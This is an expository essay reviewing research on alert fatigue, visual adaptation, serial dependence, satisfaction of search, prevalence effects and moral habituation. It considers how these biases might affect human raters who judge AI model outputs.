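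The study used the records of 112 family doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. The records contained 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. If overload led clinicians to dismiss them, those with more patients, more complicated patients, more alerts or more repeated alerts should have accepted a smaller share. If desensitisation was the cause, clinicians should have accepted a new reminder more often in the first months after its launch than later.

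Clinicians with heavier workloads, measured by appointments per year, accepted reminders about as often as those with lighter ones. But acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per appointment (95% confidence interval, 18% to 40%). About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders had already appeared that year for the same patient, and acceptance was 10% lower (5% to 14%) for each additional five percentage points of repeats. These reductions are relative, so a 30% reduction would lower an acceptance rate of 20% to 14%. For drug alerts, a higher share of repeats was also associated with lower acceptance, but the results were weaker. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of those alerts, which left little room for a further fall.

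Ancker and colleagues could test for desensitisation with only six new reminders, which had gone to 46 clinicians. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for just one of them, a reminder to give flu vaccine to patients over 65, probably because more and more of those patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three followed no clear pattern. Ancker and colleagues conclude that the data support overload from too many uninformative alerts more than desensitisation.

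That conclusion depends heavily on how they classified repeated alerts. They counted repeats for the same patient as a source of overload, reasoning that a repeated alert rarely tells the doctor anything new. A researcher studying habituation would have treated the same repeats as the main test of habituation. The finding that clinicians with more repeats accept fewer reminders fits both explanations. Low acceptance might even cause the repeats, because a doctor who ignores a reminder to order a test will probably see it again at the patient's next visit.

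The test of desensitisation was also weak. Monthly averages would hide a drop between the first exposure and the second, where the brain-imaging studies found the steepest decline. The network had also been using its software since 2003. If habituation spreads among alerts that look alike, the clinicians may have been largely habituated to a new reminder before it was launched. Ancker and colleagues mention that heavy exposure to alerts may have hidden some of the effect. They also cite a trial in which doctors' response rate to alerts about patients who might join a clinical study fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

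Clinicians who accept few alerts may still catch the important ones, since many overrides are correct. For example, a doctor may know that a patient has taken two drugs together for years without trouble. Nobody reviewed the 1.5 million alerts in the New York data to see which ones deserved a response, so the study cannot show whether the clinicians missed more of the important ones. One of the smaller studies that Ancker and colleagues summarise comes closer, because experts reviewed doctors' and pharmacists' responses to interaction alerts for the blood thinner warfarin and identified the wrong overrides. The only factor associated with these was the number of unimportant alerts that had arrived at the same time.

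### From warnings to flaws

Unlike a flaw that a rater has to find, a warning appears on the screen automatically. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australian hospitals for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* and found that they missed alerts in two ways. Some doctors no longer noticed them, mostly when the alerts were icons or flags that didn't interrupt them. Others recognised an alert from a color or a keyword and dismissed it unread. Many of the doctors who dismissed alerts this way felt no fatigue and thought they were handling them efficiently.

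Raters can fail in both ways when a flaw is as visible as a verbal tic. But an invented citation looks like a real one, so a rater who has never checked it has not experienced a flaw to get used to. The rater can still become less ready to check. The app-store experiment is relevant here because a permission list came up before every download and only 37% of the lists contained anything forbidden, so the students had to read each one to find out. An annotator who opens the two-hundredth answer in the same layout has a similar task, although looking up an article takes much longer than reading a few lines.

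Some flaws also vary more than others. A verbal tic recurs in nearly the same words, like a warning with a fixed design, while each invented citation has a new title and new authors. If the results on changing warnings carry over, raters should get used to tics faster than to invented citations. Nobody has tested this, and the design changes in those experiments were much more conspicuous than a different journal name.

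A good case for ignoring alerts in one setting may not hold in another. Checking an alert is worthwhile only if p × H is greater than k, where p is the chance that the alert is right, H is the harm from ignoring a correct one and k is the effort of checking. Suppose that checking takes a minute and that ignoring a correct alert leads to an hour of repairs. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than one alert in 60 is right, so someone who has found two correct alerts among the last 300 is sensible to stop. If H is a patient's death, the same record justifies checking every time. Ancker and colleagues cite evidence that people do adjust in roughly this way, responding to a signal about as often as it has proved right.

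This reasoning applies to software that marks doubtful sentences for a rater, and to the permission prompts of coding agents, because both can raise false alarms. Invented citations are always errors, so seeing them often is a reason to check more. A rater might still learn to ignore them if they never seem to have consequences, as the students did with the risky apps. Some doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed had stopped clicking through alerts after making a mistake, but one described becoming complacent again once it "hasn't happened for a long time".

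## Perceptual adaptation and the influence of the previous case

How something looks depends partly on what a person has just been looking at. In adaptation, the visual system comes to treat what it has been seeing as neutral, so the next thing looks different by contrast. For example, a grey field looks greenish to someone who has been staring at a red one. Serial dependence does the opposite, pulling the present judgement towards the previous item. Either could change a rater's verdicts even if the rater is not tired or bored. Researchers have looked for both effects using mammograms.

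### Adaptation to mammograms

Radiologists grade breast tissue by eye on a scale from "fatty" to "dense". The grade matters because dense tissue can hide tumours and is associated with a higher risk of cancer. *Adaptation Aftereffects in the Perception of Radiological Images* (Kompaniez, Abbey and colleagues, 2013) tested whether looking at one kind of tissue changes how the next image looks. Only six people took part, in varying combinations. None was a radiologist, and two had co-written the study. They looked at dense or fatty tissue for 60 seconds. Two blends of dense and fatty tissue then appeared side by side for a quarter of a second, and participants said whether one looked too dense or too fatty to match the other. Based on their answers, a computer adjusted the blends until they looked the same.

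After participants viewed mammograms of dense tissue, an intermediate blend of dense and fatty tissue looked fattier than it was. After they viewed fatty tissue, the blend looked denser, and this effect was stronger. The shift also appeared when participants had adapted to a series of different mammograms, so they had adapted to a type of tissue and not just to one image. As they kept viewing the same type of tissue, dense tissue also came to look less dense, and fatty tissue less fatty. For raters, the equivalent would be a fault that starts to look ordinary because it is always there.

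Adaptation may nevertheless help people find abnormalities. In *Adaptation and visual search in mammographic images* (Kompaniez-Dunigan, Abbey and colleagues, 2015), ten people without medical training, again including two of the authors, searched mammograms for an added bright spot. Before some searches, they viewed images of dense or fatty tissue for five minutes, with a new image every quarter of a second. They then found spots in the same kind of tissue about 13% faster, while the improvement in speed was smaller for the other kind. Accuracy stayed between 70% and 80% throughout.

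Participants always did the searches without adaptation first, so practice may explain part of the gain, but it cannot explain why they gained most on the type of tissue they had just watched. They found spots in dense images 139 milliseconds faster after watching dense tissue than after watching fatty tissue. In fatty images, they were 65 milliseconds faster after watching fatty tissue than after watching dense tissue. The researchers attribute this to adaptation muting the background texture, which makes the spot stand out.

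Kompaniez-Dunigan, Abbey and colleagues (2018), in *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images*, studied blur because mammograms contain less fine detail than everyday scenes. The participants were one author and 14 students, with different students in each experiment. Five people looked for a minute at an ordinary mammogram on one side of the screen and a sharpened copy on the other. Afterwards, identical test images looked too sharp on the ordinary side and too blurred on the sharpened side. Looking at mammograms also made people less sensitive to faint, coarse patterns. But when seven people searched for spots, their performance did not clearly differ between adapting to ordinary images and adapting to sharpened ones. The study did not test search without adaptation, so both kinds of image might have helped or harmed performance equally.

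According to the 2018 study, adaptation should also make things easier to see only if they differ from what people have adapted to. If reading worked the same way, adaptation might make new flaws easier to notice and recurring ones harder. For example, an annotator who had seen a verbal tic in every answer for days might spot an invented citation more easily and the tic less easily.

None of these experiments tested radiologists, and all used long, uninterrupted exposures to produce strong adaptation. Kompaniez and colleagues leave open whether the effect occurs in ordinary screening.

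### The pull of the previous image

Serial dependence affects radiologists, at least in the laboratory. For *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021) recruited 15 radiologists at a conference in Chicago and analysed the results of the 13 who finished. Each radiologist saw a blurry grey shape, standing in for a tumour, on a section of a mammogram for half a second, then adjusted a second shape until it matched the one they remembered. Each made 255 of these matches. The shapes came from a circular series of 147, each slightly different from its neighbours.

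Answers shifted about 13% of the way towards the previous shape. If that shape was ten steps away in the series, the answer moved 1.3 steps, a small shift compared with the average error of about nine steps. Twelve of the 13 radiologists showed the effect, and 11 untrained students showed it just as strongly. It occurred only when the two shapes were fairly similar and, for radiologists, only when they appeared fairly close together on the screen. The shape two back had a weaker influence, significant in only one of two analyses of the radiologists' data. The researchers detected no reliable influence from the shape three back, so the effect had largely gone after about ten seconds.

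Because grey shapes don't look much like tumours, Ren, Canas-Bajo and colleagues (2023), in *Serial dependence in perception across naturalistic generative adversarial network-generated mammogram*, used an image-generating AI model to make 2,940 realistic mammograms, arranged in 20 circular series. Eighty people without medical training did the same kind of matching task, and the analysis left out three who had pressed the space bar without adjusting anything. The previous image shifted answers by up to 2.8 steps and the image two back by up to 1.4, while the image three back had no effect. When people's answers fell in the wrong third of the series, errors towards the previous image were about seven percentage points more common than errors away from it.

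Manassi and colleagues suggest that viewing time may affect which way earlier mammograms push judgements, since their images appeared for half a second and the adaptation experiments used a minute or more. Viewing times in real reading fall between the two. The English screening readers spent about a minute on each woman's images, so a pull towards the previous image that fades in ten seconds would rarely carry over from one woman to the next. However, each match in the laboratory took only a few seconds, so the pull may have faded because other images intervened rather than because time passed.

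For a rater of AI outputs, serial dependence and habituation make opposite predictions about flaws that come one after another. Take the rater who catches 80% of flawed outputs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Suppose that the rater's impression of each output is a blend, 87% from that output and 13% from the one before, and that the cutoff for flagging stays where it was. Signal detection theory then gives these rates:

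| Previous output | Catch rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 83% | 13% |
| Sound | 74% | 7% |

The rater would catch more flaws just after seeing one, whereas a habituated rater should catch fewer. Overall sensitivity would hardly change, with d′ falling from 2.12 to 2.08 if 21% of outputs were flawed and the order were random. The 13% comes from a task about shapes, so these figures illustrate only the direction and rough size of the effect.

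### Neighbouring texts

The previous item also influences people who judge text. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, reanalysed work by crowd workers, who are paid to do short online tasks. In one task, workers used a 100-point slider to rate how well machine translations of Spanish news conveyed the right meaning. After allowing for translation quality, a score one standard deviation higher raised a reliable worker's next score by 0.03 standard deviations. The effect was more than six times as large among workers whose ratings failed the quality checks.

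A simpler comparison gives a larger figure, with translations scoring 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a poor one. Some of this gap may be due to chance, because all workers on a batch saw it in the same order, and better translations may have happened to follow good ones. The fixed order also meant that averaging many workers' scores did not remove the bias. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker their own random order, so that the errors tend to cancel out. That protects averages, but one worker's label for one output is still affected, and reward models learn from such labels.

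The previous item's influence on translation scores weakened as workers went through a batch. Among reliable workers, it was about a third as strong in the last third of the batch as in the first, probably because they were still working out how to use the scale at the start. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 crowd workers scored five items, with two workers assigned to each of the 120 possible orders. The two weakest items got lower scores the later they appeared, and the best item got somewhat higher ones. Workers apparently avoided extreme scores until they had seen the other items. An annotator new to a project might likewise score a bad answer too generously in the first hour and more harshly later, which is the opposite of what habituation would produce.

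In tasks with only two possible answers, by contrast, reasonably accurate workers were less likely to repeat their previous answer. Their odds of choosing an answer if they had just given it, rather than the other one, were about 16% lower when they judged whether one sentence followed from another and 43% lower when they judged which of two events came first. The workers may have been contrasting each item with the last, or they may have felt that a run of identical answers had gone on too long. The second explanation is the gambler's fallacy, which could make an annotator doubt a correct flag just because the last three outputs were also flawed.

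*Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) provides a much larger test, using 146,727 scores that 88 raters gave to English essays in a Chinese university entrance exam. Raters received the essays at random over five days. They gave higher scores when more of their previous nine scores had been high, even after the researchers allowed for the students' results on other parts of the exam. An essay that followed four high scores in nine would be expected to score about 0.6 points more, on a 20-point scale, than one that followed a single high score. The effect was weaker in experienced raters and in those who agreed more often with their colleagues, and it was too small to detect in seven of the 88.

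A rater who was lenient one afternoon and strict the next morning would produce much the same pattern, because the current score and the nine before it would rise and fall together. The study reports that errors in adjacent scores could be treated as independent, which is evidence against this explanation, but it did not model changes in each rater's leniency over time.

Earlier experiments on essays had mostly found contrast. College students who had just read poor essays gave mediocre ones higher scores than students who had just read good essays. Zhao and colleagues point out that these students were usually untrained and marked only a few essays. They argue that a pull toward the previous score is more likely when items are similar and raters are confident but lack the energy to compare carefully. If so, professional annotators working quickly through similar answers should show this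 pull too. But annotators can also show contrast. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator who had scored several highly subjective texts in a row reported feeling more sensitive to objectivity and giving the next texts lower subjectivity scores. In RLHF, annotators often compare answers directly, and neither the translation study nor the essay study tested how one such comparison affects the next.

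Some order effects depend on an item's position in the batch rather than on the item before it. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) covers 908 annotators who labelled tweets in batches of 50. Annotators were 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it offensive. The tweets were in random order, so there should not have been fewer offensive ones towards the end. Beck and colleagues consider fatigue or boredom a possible cause. Adaptation to offensive language would also fit, but the explanations are hard to separate because everyone who labelled a batch saw it in the same order. The study also had no agreed labels for counting misses and false alarms, so the annotators may have become less accurate or only stricter about what counts as offensive.

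### From seconds to weeks

The visual effects came from seconds or minutes of looking at images, so it is only an analogy to say that people "adapt" to a model's prose over several weeks. Their ratings could change for other reasons, such as judging becoming easier. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make*, 168 students rated ten short stories over two weeks, one a day and in random order. They tended to rate each story more favourably than the last, but did not believe that their ratings had risen. They also found the task easier and more enjoyable over time. According to the abstract of the original paper, *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, this growing ease made their judgements more positive. The students apparently mistook the ease of rating for quality in the stories. Randomising the order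 cannot remove this effect, because everyone's ratings move the same way.

Two annotators who repeatedly judged the same stylistic habit did not clearly become more tolerant of it. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examines antithesis, the contrasting of one idea with another, in research papers on language technology. The annotators marked which instances they found annoying, and later saw 80 of the items again without being told. If they had got used to the habit, they should have changed labels away from "annoying" on the repeats. One annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, while the other changed two to "annoying" and none away from it. The second annotator also found more instances annoying in the second batch, labelled on a different day, than in the first. With only two annotators and nine changed labels, the test could easily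 have missed a modest loss of annoyance. People looking for a habit may also keep noticing it for longer than people reading for something else.

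## Second flaws missed after a first, and flaws that become rare

A flaw can also affect how people judge the rest of the same answer. Radiologists have a similar problem with X-rays. After finding one abnormality, they are more likely to miss another, even one that would have been fairly easy to find by itself. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016), W. J. Tuddenham named this "satisfaction of search" in 1962, on the theory that radiologists were satisfied with the first find and stopped looking.

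Psychologists later found the same effect in students looking for the letter T among Ls. Many psychologists prefer the term "subsequent search misses", which doesn't assume a cause. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, cite an estimate that such misses account for up to a third of certain kinds of error in reading medical images.

### Three accounts of the second miss

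Nobody tested Tuddenham's explanation for about thirty years. In 1991, Berbaum and colleagues took chest X-rays that contained a real abnormality and added a conspicuous artificial one to half of them. Radiologists missed the real abnormality more often when the artificial one was present, yet spent just as long on the image. This seemed to rule out early stopping, but the total included time spent looking at the artificial abnormality. In a 2013 study of CT scans, which show the chest as a stack of slices, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with the added abnormality and 12 seconds less on the others. Total time alone would not have shown this shorter search of the other slices.

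A second explanation is that people who have found one target then look for more of the same kind. In a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 possible targets, people were less likely to miss a second target if it shared the first one's color or category, and least likely if the two were identical. They still missed some identical second targets, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The third account is that the first find uses up attention and working memory. People often miss a second target if their eyes land on it between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds after landing on the first. They miss fewer second targets if the first disappears once found. Clutter around a target also makes it harder to find when it is the second target, but not when it is the only one.

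Adamo and colleagues propose that a found target stays in working memory as a template for further search. This would use up memory and draw attention to similar things, and the effect would fade if the person kept looking. Adamo, Roque and colleagues tested this idea in *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* (2023), with 42 students and 34 people experienced in breast imaging. The computer-generated mammograms contained up to two lesions, which were masses or calcifications (specks of calcium). Every image with two lesions had two copies, each with one lesion removed, so the researchers could compare detection of the same lesion in the same tissue with and without the other lesion.

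Participants found 52% of lesions that appeared alone and 30% of second lesions, and experience made no difference to the size of this gap. Students found 37% of second lesions that were the same kind as the first but only 19% of those that were different. Experienced readers found about 30% of both, though they took longer to find the different ones. Looking for more of the same could explain some of the students' misses, but experienced readers must have missed second lesions mainly for another reason. The task was very hard, since participants marked healthy tissue in more than half of the images. Second lesions of the same kind were also exact copies of the first, which real lesions never are.

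### Ghosts in the forest

The best evidence for early stopping comes from *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026), in which 60 people without medical training looked for semi-transparent faces hidden in photographs of forests and jungles. They searched 60 scenes, with an average of 30 seconds available for each. Some scenes had no face, some had one, and some had both an obvious face and a well-camouflaged one. Participants found 58.3% of the camouflaged faces that appeared alone and 48.1% of the same faces when an obvious one was also present.

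The researchers then compared search times in scenes where people had missed the faint face, excluding the time spent answering questions about any face they had found. People searched for 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing and 12.8 seconds if they had found the obvious face. Those who tended to keep looking after finding the obvious face showed a smaller satisfaction-of-search effect. The correlation was −0.32, so differences in persistence accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the effect between people.

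Eighteen radiologists did a shorter version of the task. They found 68.5% of faint faces that appeared alone and 50.0% of those that appeared beside an obvious one. They too stopped searching sooner after finding a face.

Stopping sooner was fairly sensible in this experiment, because people who had found an obvious face had less reason to keep searching than people who had found nothing. For the untrained group, a third of the scenes with an obvious face also contained a faint one, compared with half of the scenes without an obvious face. Adamo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people searched for longer after a first find if they expected a second target. Hollingworth and colleagues accept that the other two accounts may also explain part of the effect.

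### A verbal tic beside a false claim

Suppose an answer opens by complimenting the question, as the model's answers often do, and later gives a false date. The reviewer spots the compliment. The three accounts differ on how likely the reviewer is to spot the false date as well.

| Account | False claims most at risk | Other signs in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Those that come after the tic or need looking up | The reviewer spends less time on answers with a tic and misses later tics too |
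| Looking for more of the same | Those anywhere in the text still to be read | The reviewer spends the usual time and catches later tics |
| Attention used up | Those just after the tic, especially subtle ones | The reviewer spends the usual time and catches claims further on |

These predictions are extrapolated from images, which people can search in any order, whereas they mostly read an answer from start to finish. If reviewers stop checking once they find a flaw, a tic in the first line would leave far more of the answer unchecked than one in the last. If finding the first flaw instead uses up their attention, a familiar tic should cause them to miss little else, because recognising it takes almost no effort.

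Early stopping probably also depends on what the reviewer has to decide. A reviewer who only has to mark whether the answer has a flaw can stop at the compliment, while one who has to rate style and accuracy separately still has a reason to check the date. An annotator comparing two answers may choose the one without the tic and never check either for false claims. Payment per answer would encourage this. Wolfe compares searchers to berry pickers, who do best by leaving a bush once it yields less than the average for the field. An annotator who has found one flaw may likewise gain more by moving to the next answer than by looking for a second flaw.

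Habituation to the tic could help here. A reviewer who no longer notices compliments has not found a first flaw, so none of the three accounts predicts that a compliment will make them miss the false date.

### Why people miss rare targets

Habituation should make people miss a flaw because they see it often, whereas the prevalence effect is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked untrained people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. The first two columns below give their results, and the others apply the same miss rates to 1,000 images.

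| Images with a target | Share of targets missed | Targets in 1,000 images | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 500 | 465 | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 100 | 84 | 16 |
| 1% or fewer | 30% | 10 (at 1%) | 7 | 3 |

If the targets were flaws in a model's outputs, fewer flaws would get past the rater as the model improved, even though the rater would miss a larger share of them. But a developer who counted only the flaws the rater found would overestimate the improvement, because that count would fall by a factor of about 66 while the true number fell by a factor of 50.

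Experts show the effect too. Wolfe describes a study in which radiologists read a test set of 100 mammography cases, half of them with cancer. The researchers also slipped the same cases into ordinary screening work over many months, where only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer. There, radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, more than twice the rate in the test, and raised somewhat fewer false alarms. A test differs from clinical work in other ways, but the laboratory results make rarity a likely cause.

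The leading explanation is the two-threshold model that the English mammography researchers borrowed. When targets are rare, a quick "nothing there" is nearly always right, so people learn to stop searching sooner. They also want more evidence before they call something a target. Some misses happen because people get so used to pressing the "no" key that they press it before they can stop themselves. Letting them correct their answers helps in easy searches but does not remove the effect in harder ones.

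*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, the criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.1), while sensitivity did not change reliably. The shift was greater when the drop in frequency was larger and when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that some weaker results went unpublished. The analysis also left out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible results because they lacked the necessary data. The true average may therefore be smaller, but there is little doubt that the criterion rises.

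Some of this shift is reasonable. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, a rater makes the fewest errors with

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where p is the share of flawed outputs. The example rater, with 80% hits, 10% false alarms and a d′ of 2.12, does about as well as possible when 41% of outputs are flawed, as with GPT-3. At InstructGPT's 21%, the best criterion rises from 0.17 to 0.62. A rater who adopted it would catch only 67% of flaws but wrongly flag just 4.6% of sound outputs. In 1,000 outputs, total errors would fall from 121 to 106, although missed flaws would rise from 42 to 70.

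If a miss does four times as much harm as a false alarm, the best criterion at a 21% flaw rate is slightly below zero, and the rater should catch 86% of the flaws. Raters who respond to rarity as if both errors were equally harmful will then miss too many flaws. Planting known errors in the queue is one way to make flaws less rare.

### When a category widens

People can also become more ready to flag something when it becomes rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students, who then began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. Students who saw a steady mixture did not change how they judged the dots.

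In further experiments, the shift persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. It occurred whether blue dots became rare gradually or suddenly. When threatening faces became rare in a series of 800, people judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening. In the last experiment, which is the closest to annotation, people acted as an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. After unethical proposals became scarce, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

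Levari and colleagues also made blue dots more common, and people then called fewer dots blue. If raters behave the same way, they could start to accept mild flattery they used to flag when a model flatters more often. This would look like habituation, but it would depend on how common flattery was among recent answers, not on how many times the raters had seen it.

One explanation is that people judge each item by its place among those they have recently seen. When most dots are clearly purple, a bluish-purple one stands out as blue. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), Albrecht and Spektor cite an experiment that supports this. The experiment added more extreme examples of the rare category so that ambiguous items kept their relative position, and this reduced or eliminated the effect. Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network on a changing mixture of two categories.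 Its judgments shifted the opposite way, towards the category that had become more common. They conclude that learning from a sequence of examples may not be enough on its own to produce the human effect.

### The body-image replication

Devine and colleagues extended the experiment to judgements of women's bodies, reporting in 2022 that young women called more average-sized bodies overweight as thin ones became more common and heavier ones rarer. The project Transparent Replications repeated the study with 201 women, each judging 800 computer-generated images, and found no significant effect. Its main estimate was 0.53 (95% confidence interval, −0.38 to 1.43), compared with 3.85 (3.10 to 4.61) in the original study of 419 women.

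The replication team does not regard this as strong evidence against the hypothesis, because the design had a serious weakness. The bodies that people found hardest to classify were in the category that became rare, so participants hardly saw them in the trials that mattered for the test. One of these images appeared only 51 times in the last 20,000 presentations to participants for whom thin bodies became more common.

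Devine and two co-authors agreed in a reply in Transparent Replications (2024). Their analysis of the replication data gave an 87% probability that the effect was in the predicted direction, and the effect was significant when they pooled both studies. They called the replication weak to moderate evidence for the hypothesis. However, two thirds of the pooled participants came from the original study. Both studies used the same flawed design, so the flaw alone cannot easily explain why their confidence intervals do not overlap. The original estimate was probably too high, and it is uncertain whether the effect extends to women's bodies. The replication does not directly challenge the results for dots, where participants saw many ambiguous shades throughout.

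### Feedback and known rates

Feedback explains much of the apparent contradiction between the dot experiment and the prevalence effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the task and told some people after each dot whether they had been right. Those people called fewer dots blue as blue became rare, whereas people without feedback called more dots blue. When targets are rare, people who get feedback learn that most of their "no" answers are correct and most of their errors are false alarms. Without feedback, a long run of "no" answers may make people suspect that they are missing something.

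Withholding feedback does not always widen a category. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), 25 novices and 21 medical professionals looked for abnormal white blood cells that can indicate leukaemia. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report abnormal cells when the share of these cells fell from 50% to 20%, though the shift was smaller among the professionals. Without feedback, neither group's willingness to report them changed reliably. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) reports a similar pattern for images of skin lesions, with only a weak, non-significant widening when people had no feedback.

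Lyu and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that categories widen most reliably when people get no feedback, don't know how common the targets are and have no clear standard for judging them. Knowing that targets are rare can produce the usual prevalence effect even without feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography task in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer, even though it was rare.

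### What an improving model does to its raters

Raters will therefore probably become more lenient towards an improving model when a flaw is clearly defined and they know it has become rare. Invented citations are clearly defined, and raters might learn that they have become rare from a developer's announcement or from feedback that keeps confirming their approvals. Looking up a citation also takes effort, so raters can save time by stopping early.

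Raters will probably become harsher when a flaw has no clear boundary and nobody tells them how common it is or corrects their judgements. For example, as blatant praise disappears, an ordinary "good point" may start to look like flattery. The blood-cell results suggest that, without feedback, raters' judgements will change little for many flaws between these extremes.

The effects on a developer's figures could be large. When the share of flawed outputs falls from 41% to 21%, the example rater's flags drop from 387 to 247 per 1,000 outputs if the criterion stays the same. If the rater instead adopts the criterion that minimises errors, flags drop to 177, which slightly exaggerates the improvement. If the rater's category widens until false alarms reach 25%, with d′ unchanged, there are about 390 flags, and the improvement disappears from the figures.

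Widening a category is sometimes appropriate. In Levari and colleagues' examples, a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. A developer who wants each model to be better than the last may welcome raters who start objecting to milder flattery, but measuring whether flattery has declined requires raters to keep the same standard.

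Raters may also be slow to readjust when a model gets worse. In the blood-cell experiment, people who saw few abnormal cells at the end of a first part with feedback remained reluctant to report them in the next part, where half the cells were abnormal and there was no feedback. Annotators used to a reliable model could similarly keep flagging too few flaws after a faulty update.

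## Repeated exposure to harmful material: moderators and red-teamers

An annotator may spot every racist joke that a model writes and still become less bothered by them over time. If the annotator scores harm from 1 to 7, the scores will drift down. If the form has only a box marked "harmful", the same change will look as if the annotator is spotting fewer of the jokes. Most experiments on mammograms, warnings and rare targets tested whether people notice something, so they are poor evidence of how seriously people take it.

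### When wrongdoing becomes familiar

The moral repetition effect is a tendency to condemn a misdeed less if one has heard about it before. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reported seven experiments in which 3,301 participants judged misdeeds ranging from everyday wrongs to business scandals. They rated a misdeed as less unethical and less deserving of punishment if they had already read the same description.

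In those experiments, only minutes separated one reading from the next. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, tested the effect in daily life. They texted 607 people five headlines a day for 15 days and paid them to reply with how interesting they found each one. Eight headlines described invented misdeeds, such as a flight attendant slapping a crying baby, and each was sent between one and 15 times. On the 16th day, participants rated how unethical the eight familiar misdeeds and eight new ones were, from 0 to 100. The familiar ones averaged 79.40 and the new ones 80.85.

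This difference is very small, at 0.12 standard deviations of the individual changes. That is about half the figure in two of Effron's earlier experiments, where ratings fell by 3 points. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 55% of people would have become more lenient and 45% harsher. Participants also differed in how harshly they rated misdeeds in general, with a standard deviation of 12.7 points. An output's score should therefore depend much more on who rates it than on how often that person has seen something like it. But averaging many raters' scores evens out the differences between people without removing the shift.

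Each further view lowered ratings by less than the one before. In the best-fitting model, ratings fell by 0.80 points times the natural logarithm of the number of views. The second view lowered them by 0.55 points and the sixteenth by only 0.05, for a total drop of 2.2 points after 16 views. If the curve continued that far, 1,000 views would lower ratings by less than six points.

Pillai and colleagues think repetition works mainly by weakening anger. Familiar misdeeds made participants 2.08 points less angry, and each point of anger was associated with 0.47 points of condemnation, so the drop in anger accounts for about one point (2.08 × 0.47), or two thirds of the effect. Familiar misdeeds also seemed less unusual, which accounted for another quarter of a point. But participants rated their anger and condemnation in the same survey, so these figures can't prove that one caused the other.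 Effron's experiments provide better evidence, because the effect disappeared when participants were told to judge by reason and not emotion. Written criteria for harm might protect annotators in the same way.

Recognising a fault does not prevent habituation to it. *Misinformation and Morality* (Effron and Raj, 2019) found that people thought sharing a fake headline was less unethical if they had seen it before, even when it was labelled false and they didn't believe it. *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation of fake news* (Orchinik and colleagues, 2025) replicated the result with a larger set of headlines.

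Repetition can also make a misdeed seem worse if it suggests that many people are talking about it. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, tested this in five experiments with 3,939 people. When participants learned that each familiar misdeed had drawn over a million negative reactions, repetition still dulled their feelings but no longer lowered their condemnation. A failure may therefore keep seeming serious if a whole team keeps complaining about it, but an annotator who works through a queue alone doesn't hear those complaints.

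Most of these experiments repeated one description word for word, whereas a model's racist jokes differ from one another. The online supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation* includes an experiment that comes a little closer to this case. In it, 1,003 people read headlines about the same misdeed from different news outlets, and repetition still lowered their ratings by 1.9 points. But the headlines all concerned a single event, so the result doesn't show whether reading a hundred different racist jokes makes the next one seem milder.

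### Changes in moderators' judgement

Content moderators, who decide which posts an online platform should remove, see far more harmful material than most people. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested whether moderators are prone to this effect, which is the tendency to find a claim more believable if you have seen it before. During their shifts, 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19. After some questionnaires, they judged the accuracy of the same 16 headlines and of 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones.

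The shift was about the same for true and false headlines. In signal detection terms, the moderators' ability to tell true from false (d′) did not change, but they needed more evidence to call a familiar claim false (the criterion, c). A single earlier viewing produced this shift. Moderators see some false claims many times at work, but the experiment did not track their decisions there.

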